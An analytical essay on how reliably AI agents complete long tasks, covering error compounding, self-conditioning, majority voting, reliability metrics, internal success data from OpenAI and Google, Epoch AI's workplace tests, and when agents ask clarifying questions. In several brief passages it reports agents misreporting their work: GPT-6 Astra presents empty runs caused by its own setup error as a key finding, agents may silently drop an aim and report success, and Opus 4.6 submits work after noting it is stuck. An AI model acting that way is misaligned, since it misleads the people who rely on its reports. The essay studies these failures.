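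The second assumption is false for a coding agent, which can run its program, get an error message and change the line back. An agent that generates a million tokens during a task and succeeds half the time can average no more than about one fatal, unrepaired mistake per 1.4 million tokens. That rate is much more plausible if most tokens could have been different without harm and the agent repairs many of its real errors than if it has to choose every token correctly.

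A weaker form of LeCun's argument still holds. The agent that repairs 99% of its errors has a 90% chance of finishing 1,000 steps, but 37% for 10,000 and about 0.005% for 100,000. Repairing a fixed 99% of errors lets the agent take on tasks 100 times longer with the same chance of success, but that chance still falls toward zero as tasks get longer. To handle longer and longer projects, agents have to make fewer errors or repair a larger share of them, and they can only repair errors they detect.

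Sinha and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion from the same arithmetic, which is that time horizons can keep doubling even as gains in accuracy per step shrink. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects its mistakes has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would look negligible on a test of single steps, therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer.

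### Models that follow their own mistakes

The assumption that accuracy stays constant also turned out to be wrong, and this error makes LeCun's argument too optimistic. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure must come from carrying out a known plan incorrectly.

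Nearly all the models got the first turn right. Without reasoning before answering, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, completed fewer than 15 turns at a 50% success rate. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation grew longer.

A model's accuracy might fall during a long conversation because of the length itself or because the model reacts to earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, the experimenters replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. Smaller models were less accurate than on the first turn even when the history had no errors, so length did matter. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect after 100 correct turns but still got worse after incorrect ones.

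Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It probably happens because training on ordinary text teaches a model to continue a document in the same pattern, and a document full of wrong sums is most likely to continue with another wrong sum.

The effect vanished in Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. They were equally accurate on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards getting the task right instead of continuing the pattern, or because these models worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Given all the words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers and Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432, both with at least 80% accuracy.

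Those figures are now out of date, since every model in the study is from 2025 or earlier and nearly all of today's agents reason before they act. Zhao's later experiments suggest that reasoning solved only part of the problem. Even while reasoning, Qwen3-8B did worse on the first half of longer problems, before it had made any mistakes in the second half.

Real agents can also be misled by their own errors in subtler ways than copying wrong sums. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that other researchers had annotated, looking for cases where an agent repeated an earlier mistake until the run failed. They found roughly this pattern in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on simulated household chores. They acknowledge that judging which steps were mistakes is subjective. A model that reasons well about each step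 can still keep working from a false belief it recorded an hour earlier, and the adding task would not reveal this.

### Tool calls, lost plans and memory

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, looked for such breakdowns in more realistic work. They ran ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. With the simpler of two harnesses, average success fell from 76% on the shortest tasks, which would take a person less than five minutes, to 52% on the longest, which would take more than two hours.

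The data from Khanal and colleagues do not really support their conclusion that success falls faster than compounding predicts. One of their main examples is Qwen3 30B, which solved 76% of the short tasks and 22% of tasks of 30 minutes to two hours. They calculate that a constant failure rate would give it 33% on the longer tasks, but they treat these as four times as long as the short ones. The longer tasks take humans at least six times as long, which lowers the prediction to 19% or less, below the actual result. Over the whole range, the tasks get at least 24 times longer. A constant failure rate would have reduced 76% to well under 1%, but the models still solved half of the longest tasks.

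Success falls more with task length in programming than in document processing. On a scale that gives partial credit, programming scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a programming task that takes a person the same time needs 15 to 25. This would help explain the difference if errors compound with the number of actions an agent takes rather than with the time a person would need.

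Some agents were more likely to fail before completing even the first subtask when the whole task was longer. GLM-4.5 Air did so in 1% of its short runs and 25% of its longest ones, and DeepSeek V3 in 2% and 11%. This resembles Zhao's finding that the beginning of a long task is harder than a short task, although the first subtask of a long project may just be bigger.

The study also reports "meltdowns", in which an agent supposedly loses its plan and starts looping or contradicting itself. The meltdown rate reached 19% on the longest tasks for DeepSeek V3, one of the best models, and was zero for several weak ones. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to stronger models attempting more ambitious strategies.

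That is hard to accept because the detector measures how varied the last five or so tool calls are. At the threshold used, it can be triggered only when that window includes at least four different tools. An agent that reads a file, searches the web, writes a file and runs a test could count as melting down, while one that calls the same tool again and again would not. The figures probably reflect how many tools a model uses more than how often it loses its plan.

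The second harness let agents save notes and added those notes to the prompt on every turn, which ought to help agents that lose track of their plans. It did not improve any model's long-task score, and it lowered the scores of six models. This was a very basic form of memory, and well-designed harnesses may do better.

### A million steps without an error

If errors build up in long contexts, one remedy is to keep every context short. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme version of this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle where the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

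A separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, produced each move. The prompt contained only the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position, and the system passed both to the next call.

They then had copies of the model vote on every move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. The system threw out any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because preliminary tests had shown that these were signs of faulty reasoning. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

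If each answer is right with probability q and all the wrong answers agree, the chance that the right one wins with a lead of k votes is

q^k / (q^k + (1 − q)^k)

With an error rate of one in 1,000, a model working alone would have almost no chance of making a million moves without a mistake. If each move must win by three votes, the chance of a wrong move falls to about one in a billion, and the chance of a perfect solution rises to about 99.9%. The system did solve the puzzle without a mistake.

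The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per step. But the computation needed rises exponentially with the number of steps given to each call, because two copies of a model rarely produce the same long sequence of correct moves. The method therefore depends on giving each call very few steps.

Voting also depends on copies of the model making different mistakes. When GPT-4.1 mini was tested twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, no move was wrong in both runs. In the full puzzle, though, a few moves were unusually hard, and one took 18 rounds of voting. If the model had reliably preferred a wrong answer on any one of the million moves, voting would have confirmed the mistake. Zhao also tried the Towers of Hanoi but did not use the results for the main test, partly because the failures were concentrated on one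 systematic error.

Sinha and colleagues gained much less from voting than Meyerson and colleagues did. On their adding task, a majority vote at every turn helped Gemma3 12B only slightly, far less than letting it reason did. One plausible reason is that their voters all worked from the same long history, including its mistakes, while each of Meyerson and colleagues' voters started with just the current position.

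The million-step result is good evidence that length alone does not make failure inevitable. It is weaker evidence about engineering projects, because people supplied the strategy and divided the work into steps that each had one right answer. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish such execution from insight, the creation of ideas and plans, which they mostly leave to future work. An agent told to "make our training jobs cheaper" would have to work out the steps before voting could be applied to them.

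### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Two runs of the same task can differ in the agent's random choices, the wording of the request and the state of the tools, and a long project exposes the agent to more of this variation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures in total, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

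| Dimension | Meaning | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeated runs go the same way | Variation in results, in the actions taken and their order, and in cost and time |
| Robustness | Small changes do little harm | Success after tool faults, changed data formats or rewording, divided by normal success |
| Predictability | The agent's confidence matches its results | Whether 80% confidence means 80% success, and whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
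| Safety | Failures do limited damage | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violation is |

The overall score averages the first three dimensions. Safety stays separate because an average could hide a rare disaster. For example, an agent could behave well 99% of the time and delete a database the other 1%.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used the 165 GAIA questions and 26 customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, leaving out 24 τ-bench tasks that other researchers had found to contain errors. Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. They also reworded every request in five ways, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

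Over two years of releases, models solved many more tasks, but their overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Most coped well when tools failed, yet many did worse when someone rephrased the request. The newest models stated their confidence more accurately and broke fewer rules. On GAIA, however, they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong, and some were worse.

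The poor showing on consistency needs careful reading. For each task, the measure of consistent results is (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed. A task solved in all five runs scores 1, and so does a task failed in all five. Four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. A model that progresses from never solving a task to solving it three times in five has become more useful, but its consistency drops from 1 to 0.04. This may partly explain why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. (The 2026 version also corrects a mistake in how an earlier preprint calculated this measure, so older summaries may contain wrong figures.)

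A similar problem affects one of Khanal and colleagues' headline results, that success rates varied more between long tasks than between short ones for the four best models, but not for the weakest. Most of this pattern follows from the average success rates, though they interpreted high variation as a sign of capability. A model that solves 94% of short tasks and 83% of long ones has more room to vary on the long ones. Those averages alone predict that the variance would grow about 2.4-fold, and they measured a 2.6-fold increase.

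Their other evidence for separating reliability from capability is better. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B solved 75% and 76% of the shortest tasks, but 55% and 34% of the longest. Someone who had tested only short tasks would have had no reason to prefer either model.

How much these failures matter depends on whether a person reviews the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably can be a useful assistant if someone checks its work before it takes effect, but may be unacceptable if no one does.

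### When another attempt helps

Unlike a consistently bad agent, an inconsistent one may succeed if it tries again. How much retrying could help depends on the share of tasks the agent solves only some of the time. Near GPT-5's 50% horizon, METR's tasks split about equally into those the model always, sometimes and never solved.

Suppose each attempt at a task in the "sometimes" group has a 50% chance of success. With one attempt per task, the success rate across all tasks is then 50%. With five attempts and a perfect way to pick out a successful one, the rate rises to 66%, and further attempts could not raise it above 67%. If each attempt at every task instead had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would raise the rate to 97%.

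The same split makes the agent more dependable than its average suggests. It would succeed five times in a row on 34% of the tasks, compared with 3% if it had a 50% chance on every task. Khanal and colleagues quote an older result from τ-bench with the same pattern. GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of attempts at retail tasks and had a 25% chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, that chance would have been 2%.

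In METR's data, a task that an agent "never" completes is one it failed every time in about six runs. An agent with a 10% chance of success would fail six times in a row more than half the time, so agents would probably complete some of these apparently impossible tasks if they had more attempts.

Extra attempts help much less without a way to recognise a good result. Taking a majority vote among five runs would raise a 60% chance of success to 68%, but lower a 40% chance to 32% if the failed runs all gave the same wrong answer. In practice, two versions of a large program would rarely be identical, whether they worked or failed, so the vote might not produce a majority.

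Retries may be more valuable on longer tasks. Of the longest software tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 could solve at all, it solved most on only some attempts, so a second or third attempt could often have succeeded where the first failed. But each retry of a week-long task takes as many resources as the first attempt, and a person or an automated check still has to determine which attempt worked.

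## How do agents do on real work rather than benchmark tasks?

METR's tasks come with full instructions and a program that scores the result, and nobody intervenes while the agent runs. At work, a colleague may correct the agent halfway, take over the job or abandon it. In autumn 2026, OpenAI, Google and the research group Epoch AI each published results from their own work, and agents did much worse on that work than their time horizons on METR's tasks suggest. The size of the gap is less certain, because nobody has measured this work as carefully as METR measures its tasks.

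### OpenAI's records of its own researchers

In September 2026 OpenAI published an analysis of how often coding agents had succeeded at tasks from its research staff between January and July. It counted anyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The tasks were whatever these people had asked for in their work, so OpenAI had to estimate how long each would have taken a person. It used an AI agent to classify the outcomes.

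It counted only tasks whose outcomes could be confirmed, which probably makes agents look better than they are. It is usually possible to tell whether a bug fix worked, but it may never be clear whether a plan for next month's experiments was good. Agents tend to be weak on tasks of the second kind.

Success rates generally rose over the period in several ranges of task length. Agents still needed a lot of steering, especially on complex tasks. In more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in this study, a person intervened with a correction or decision while the agent was working. Researchers gave agents little high-level planning to do, so the success rates provide almost no evidence of how well agents would do it.

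OpenAI published a second study on 18 November, with a revised method and a stricter measure, the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), this share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

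In the earlier study, more than half of the successes in the longer band needed help. If the same was true in October, agents finished over 70% of these tasks in total, at least half of those with someone's help. The two studies used different methods, so this is only a rough guide to how much the help adds.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. The other 75% includes any tasks that an agent finished after a person stepped in, so TechRadar's report that agents failed 75% of complex inference coding tasks (Udinmwen, 2026) goes too far.

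None of these percentages measures reliability in the narrow sense, because researchers normally have an agent try each task only once. Without repeated runs like METR's, nobody can tell how many of the failed tasks the agent would have completed on another attempt.

An agent that usually needs help can still be very useful. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and that more than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep access to the best agents for three months. The same researchers complained about "AI slop" and the agents' research judgement. They highly value agents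 that they can supervise, which is weak evidence about how the agents would do alone.

### Better agents or better delegation?

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% does not show how much the agents themselves changed. A change in the mix of tasks can produce a large rise on its own. Suppose an agent succeeds on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference coding tasks in both March and October. If monitoring makes up a fifth of its work in March and three fifths in October, its overall success rate rises from 36% to 57%.

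Sorting tasks by length does not remove this problem, because a three-hour monitoring job and a three-hour coding job fall in the same band. Researchers also learn how to write requests that agents handle well, which benefits the company and raises the success rate even if the model does not improve.

Success rates can also understate improvement, because people trust agents with harder work as the agents get better. The September study found that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks, so an agent could get much better while its success rate stayed flat.

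At least some of the improvement is probably real. The Rundown AI describes the 5.7 workdays of daily agent runtime as an elevenfold increase. If researchers had merely become choosier, they would probably have handed over less work, not much more. This is not conclusive, because runtime also grows when agents spend longer on the same tasks. A better test would give each new model the same sample of real requests from March, with the code as it stood then.

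### An 80% horizon of minutes

Naam used the companies' internal data to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do at work. Under METR's logistic formula, a success rate near one half on tasks of several hours can correspond roughly to an 80% horizon of minutes. The calculation below treats tasks in OpenAI's shorter band as 2.8 hours long and those in the longer band as 5.7 hours long, which are the bands' midpoints on METR's logarithmic scale.

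| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted success, 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Unassisted success, 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The October result agrees with Naam's. Naam finds that, at 80% success, benchmark-based estimates for the same models are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The benchmark horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, so these ratios imply internal horizons of about 16 minutes and 9 minutes. The Google figure uses data Google published with its model Gemini 4 Argon.

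Naam also gives much larger ratios, based on the best model available on 1 September. A reconstruction from benchmark scores puts that model's horizon at 26.7 hours at 80% success, which is 133 times Naam's central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes, which barely differ from those behind the smaller ratios. The ratios are larger mostly because Naam replaced the benchmark horizon of the models that the companies' staff were using with that of the best model anywhere, so the smaller ratios are fairer.

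Even those figures may be too high. The earlier estimate of four to eight hours for GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon on METR's tasks is 15 to 30 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. At 50% success, a 40-hour week is 18 times the two and a quarter hours in the table. A gap this large would matter a great deal to anyone planning to give agents week-long projects based on METR's chart.

The exact figure of 16 minutes is not very reliable, though, because every task in both bands is longer than that and the curve has to extend far beyond the data. October figures of 45% and 36% would have implied an 80% horizon of 9 minutes, while 47% and 34% would have implied 25 minutes. The same changes move the 50% horizon only between 1.95 and 2.4 hours.

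This also affects Naam's argument that progress on real work is far slower than forecasts assume. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. In the table, too, the 80% horizon hardly changes between March and October. But the 50% horizon grows 2.6-fold in those seven months, doubling about every five months. This is slower than the 3.6 months reported for METR's tasks, but the gap is much smaller than it is for the 80% horizon. Researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could distort both calculations.

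### Objections to the comparison

Naam lists three objections to the comparison, one of which is that the index used to match models may be the wrong one. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and Naam converts scores on it into hours on METR's tasks to get the benchmark horizons. A model that is unusually strong in mathematics would get a high score and therefore a long horizon, even if it were worse at software.

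Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model 166 on the whole index, 170 on the mathematics version and 164 on the software version. Using the software score would lower Astra by two points, which is half its lead over OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 162. The gap is a ratio of 33, or about five doublings, which would take 18 months at the recent pace of progress on METR's tasks. Correcting the index for Astra's strength in mathematics would therefore close only a small part of it.

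The conversion into hours is a more serious weakness. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of several days, which METR could barely measure when the models came out. Naam's largest ratios compare company data with this part of METR's scale.

Impossible tasks are a stronger objection. Benchmark designers try to remove tasks that nobody could complete, but people at work often ask for impossible things, such as reproducing a result that was a fluke, fixing a fault in another company's hardware, or reading a file the agent has no permission to open. These requests may count against the agent in a company's records, even though no employee could have met them.

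If a quarter of OpenAI's tasks in both bands were impossible, success on the rest would be 61% and 47% instead of 46% and 35%. The implied 50% horizon would rise from 2 hours 13 minutes to almost five hours, and the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 58 minutes. The 80% horizon on METR's tasks, at four to eight hours, would still be about four to eight times as long. A quarter is only a guess, but impossible tasks could account for much of the gap, though not all of it.

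Some unnecessary interventions would have a similar effect. If a researcher added a preference ten minutes into a task that the agent would have finished acceptably anyway, OpenAI's measure would no longer count that task as an unassisted success. This can't happen in METR's tasks, which involve no one who could interrupt the agent.

The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, in which case their data would be a poor guide to the best agents. Anthropic has published an estimate, reported by The Rundown AI, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. To "lead" a task means to complete most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights the tasks by human working time and partly relies on Claude's own ratings. This estimate can't be converted into a horizon, because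 a long task that Claude led with frequent corrections counts towards the 26% but would not count as an unassisted success at OpenAI. METR has also examined Anthropic's internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted much of what METR found most informative.

Public benchmarks from the time show no large lead. The October issue of the newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra share first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index with 169, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 tie on 166. But Naam argues that benchmarks are a poor guide to real work, so these scores can't rule out a lead that appears only in real work.

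Google claims less than OpenAI about how much agents speed up its research overall. OpenAI wrote in September that its findings were consistent with a broad impression among its staff that agents were meaningfully accelerating research. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. It found that AI was automating some components of this work but that people remained involved. Even so, the internal 80% horizons Naam derives for the two companies are within a factor of two of each other, so the short horizons are less likely to come from a peculiarity of OpenAI's records. Both horizons still have the problems of estimated task lengths and impossible requests.

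Naam is probably right that there is a large gap, but a factor of about ten is easier to defend than a factor of a hundred. A cleaner comparison would use real tasks that a competent person could certainly complete, and nobody would be allowed to interrupt.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, researcher Anson Ho gave the best available agents some regular tasks from his job. They failed all of them. Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

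Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham expanded the experiment in October 2026. They gave six models 11 tasks from Epoch's work in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research project design. Mantell and Stewart write that each model received about the same context as a new employee would, with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

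In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch graded agents' work against the standards it applies to its employees. A score is the share of items on a marking scheme that the work satisfied, and 100% would mean Epoch could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. On every task, Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

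A model can therefore score 65% without passing any tasks. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it meets all ten only about 1% of the time. It would need a 93% chance on each to meet all ten half the time. Requirements also differ in difficulty, and Hong and colleagues warn that the models may have earned their points on the easier ones. For instance, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

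A small mistake can spoil a whole piece of research. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token budget, the maximum amount of text they could produce, too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Setting the budget too low is an ordinary mistake, but a careful researcher who saw a fifth of the runs come back empty would have suspected the setup.

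Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. When analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the standard Epoch would expect of a contractor.

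The 17-point difference is some evidence that companies' models can differ more at real work than on benchmarks, though the estimate is imprecise because there were so few tasks. The difference is also too small to suggest that Anthropic's agents no longer had the problem, because Fable 5.2 still produced nothing that Epoch would have accepted from an employee without changes.

Hong repeatedly found the same faults in the research tasks. Models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. These faults look systematic, unlike the occasional failures of an agent that usually succeeds. A model that settles for its first attempt on one research question will probably do the same on the next, and rerunning it would just produce another first attempt.

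Epoch's results fit OpenAI's in one respect. Models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement. But Epoch's work is not software engineering. An organisation that writes short reports for the public may care more about selection and presentation than a team that maintains a database would. The share of accepted work could be higher where "good enough" is easier to define.

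### How this work differs from a benchmark

Much of the information needed for real work is missing from the request. It may be in a colleague's head, an old message or a document whose name the agent doesn't know. Agents can recover some of it by searching. OpenAI's staff report that agents are excellent at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure, and several teams that used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, with one team ending them altogether. The facts missing from these troubleshooting requests were mostly in code, logs and error messages, which an agent can read.

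Unwritten preferences are harder for agents to infer. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic, and the model produced a chart with more information than a reader could take in. Epoch's designer made a simple one from the same request. A person could see from the examples how much Epoch leaves out, so more context alone would not necessarily have fixed the problem.

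A benchmark task usually gives the agent its own copy of the code, and nothing outside the task depends on what it does. In a company, other people are editing the same code and running programs that rely on it. An agent might make a function twice as fast and pass its tests, but break another team's software by changing the order of the results. This may partly explain the wide spread in OpenAI's figures, since an agent that monitors a training run mainly reads and reports, while new serving code has to work with many other components. The figures don't establish this, and the two kinds of work may also differ in length and in how clearly researchers describe them.

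Requirements can also change during the work. In the example of the company that wants cheaper training jobs, an engineer might learn that the cheapest machines will soon be unavailable and tell the agent to drop its plan. OpenAI would record an intervention even though the agent had done nothing wrong. Epoch's test fixed the requests in advance and allowed no help, and the models still fell short, so changing requirements can explain only part of the gap.

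Results also depend on the grader, because a program checks only the properties its author specified, while a person can reject work for a fault nobody anticipated. The Remote Labor Index, a collection of freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and web apps, therefore uses human graders. They compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered and decide whether a client would accept it. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and that Claude Fable 5, an earlier model than those in Epoch's tests, later reached 15.8%. That rate is still low, but the sixfold rise means human grading can still show progress.

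A human grader doesn't always require perfection before handing work over, either. Epoch dropped the task of making a basic chart from its test because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable one on the first attempt most of the time. Epoch has since partly automated that step in its daily work. An employee can see at a glance whether a basic chart is wrong, so an occasional failure does little harm. A faulty experiment like Astra's could take much longer to spot.

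## What happens when the goal is ambiguous or the priorities are unstated?

An agent can carry out every step of a task well and still produce the wrong thing because the request left something out and the agent guessed wrong. For the company that wants cheaper training jobs, this could happen in at least three ways.

An engineer might ask an agent to make jobs cheaper without saying what "cheaper" covers. The agent might then move the jobs to slower machines that cost less, when the engineer was mostly worried about the hours researchers spend waiting. The bill would fall and every test would pass, but someone would have to undo the work.

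The request's aims might conflict. For example, cutting the bill by 20% without delaying any experiments may be impossible if experiments account for most of the bill. An agent that drops one aim without saying so can report success on the other, and the engineer may not find out until a team complains.

Even a clear and consistent request can leave out how the work ranks against the company's other work. An agent might spend a week successfully halving the cost of a job that the company plans to retire next month. A more detailed ticket might not have helped, since the engineer who wrote it may not have known about the plan either. Anthropic's list of shortcomings includes organisational priorities separately from ambiguous tasks.

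Most experiments cover missing details and conflicting aims, which researchers can create by editing a task's instructions. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) put 1,131 such problems into 300 software and database tasks. One database question is about "quick" pit stops but doesn't define "quick". In one software task, a requirement gives administrators a special privilege, but guidance from another source contradicts it.

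### When is a question worth the interruption?

An agent that notices a gap can ask or guess. It should ask when the expected cost of a wrong guess exceeds the cost of the interruption:

p × L > c

An agent should ask about an ambiguous request when the chance of misreading it, multiplied by the time a misreading would waste, exceeds the time a question would take. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a misreading that would waste three eight-hour days, and a question would take half an hour. Guessing wastes 0.3 × 24 = 7.2 hours on average, more than 14 times as long as asking takes. With these times, the agent should ask unless the chance of a misreading is below about 2% (0.5/24).

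Whether an agent should guess or ask depends on what counts as a loss. If the agent can redo three days of human work overnight for $100 of computing, and asking takes half an hour of the engineer's time, which costs $50, guessing is the better choice because it wastes $30 on average. That assumes the engineer would spot a mistake at once. The loss is much larger if nobody notices until other teams have built on the result.

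Interruptions also add up. Fifty half-hour questions take 25 hours, which is more than the three working days they were supposed to save. Trinh and colleagues therefore score agents on both the share of gaps they ask about and the share of their questions that address a real gap.

A harder problem is that the agent has to estimate p itself. If it is 99% sure of a reading that actually has a 30% chance of being wrong, it will put the expected loss at about 15 minutes and go ahead. An overconfident agent could therefore follow the rule and still guess far too often.

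### Why training can reward guessing

If a reinforcement learning task states everything the agent needs, asking a question only uses up steps. If the task leaves something out but nobody in the training environment can reply, guessing is still the better policy. An agent with a 70% chance of guessing correctly gets full marks 70% of the time, while an agent that waits for an answer gets nothing. A wrong guess scores zero like any other failure, no matter how many days it would have wasted at a real company. Training on such tasks therefore strengthens guessing, even where the formula clearly favours asking.

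Benchmarks have the same bias. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real software issues, leaves out those that human reviewers found underspecified. This makes it a fairer test of programming, but it also removes the cases in which asking a question would have helped the agent.

AI companies publish little about their training tasks, so outsiders can't confirm that this is why agents guess. The best evidence is that changing the reward changes the behaviour. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open-weight model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a real gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. On tasks it had not seen, the model asked better questions and completed more of the work. Training on database tasks alone improved its questions on software tasks, and vice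 versa, so it had probably learned something more general than which database terms tend to be vague. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures which kinds of missing information affect success the most, then uses the results to train models to ask questions.

### What happens when agents are allowed to ask

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), originally titled *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, is an early controlled study. It used GPT-4o to shorten the issues in SWE-bench Verified so that important details were missing. Agents worked from the full issue, from the shortened issue with nobody to ask, or from the shortened issue with a simulated user who had the full text. In the last condition, the prompt required agents to ask questions.

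The answers helped every model. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full descriptions, Deepseek-v2 reached 59% of its own, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

The experimenters then made asking questions optional, mixed complete issues with shortened ones, and varied the prompt. In the neutral prompt, they told the agent it could ask if anything was unclear, and in the strong one, that questions were critical to success. The table shows the share of issues on which each model asked a question.

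| Model | Incomplete issues, neutral prompt | Complete issues, neutral prompt | Incomplete issues, strong prompt | Complete issues, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

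Llama asked about nearly everything when strongly encouraged to, whether or not anything was missing. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it solved fully specified issues about as well as Sonnet 4, so programming skill doesn't necessarily come with good judgement about when to ask. However, the study counted only questions in an agent's first three turns, so an agent that read the code for longer before asking would count as never having asked.

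Many gaps in a task only become visible during the work. In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description.

Trinh and colleagues tested four models from early 2026 and counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. With all the information provided, the models solved 67–85% of the software tasks. When they had to decide for themselves whether to ask, they solved 1–9%. On database tasks, success fell from 86–91% to 5–39%. Each task had about four gaps, and an agent had to resolve all of them. An agent with a 61% chance of finding each gap would find all four about 14% of the time.

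The models failed for different reasons. OpenAI's models rarely detected that anything was missing, which amounts to setting p far too low. Opus 4.6 often detected it, but in 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

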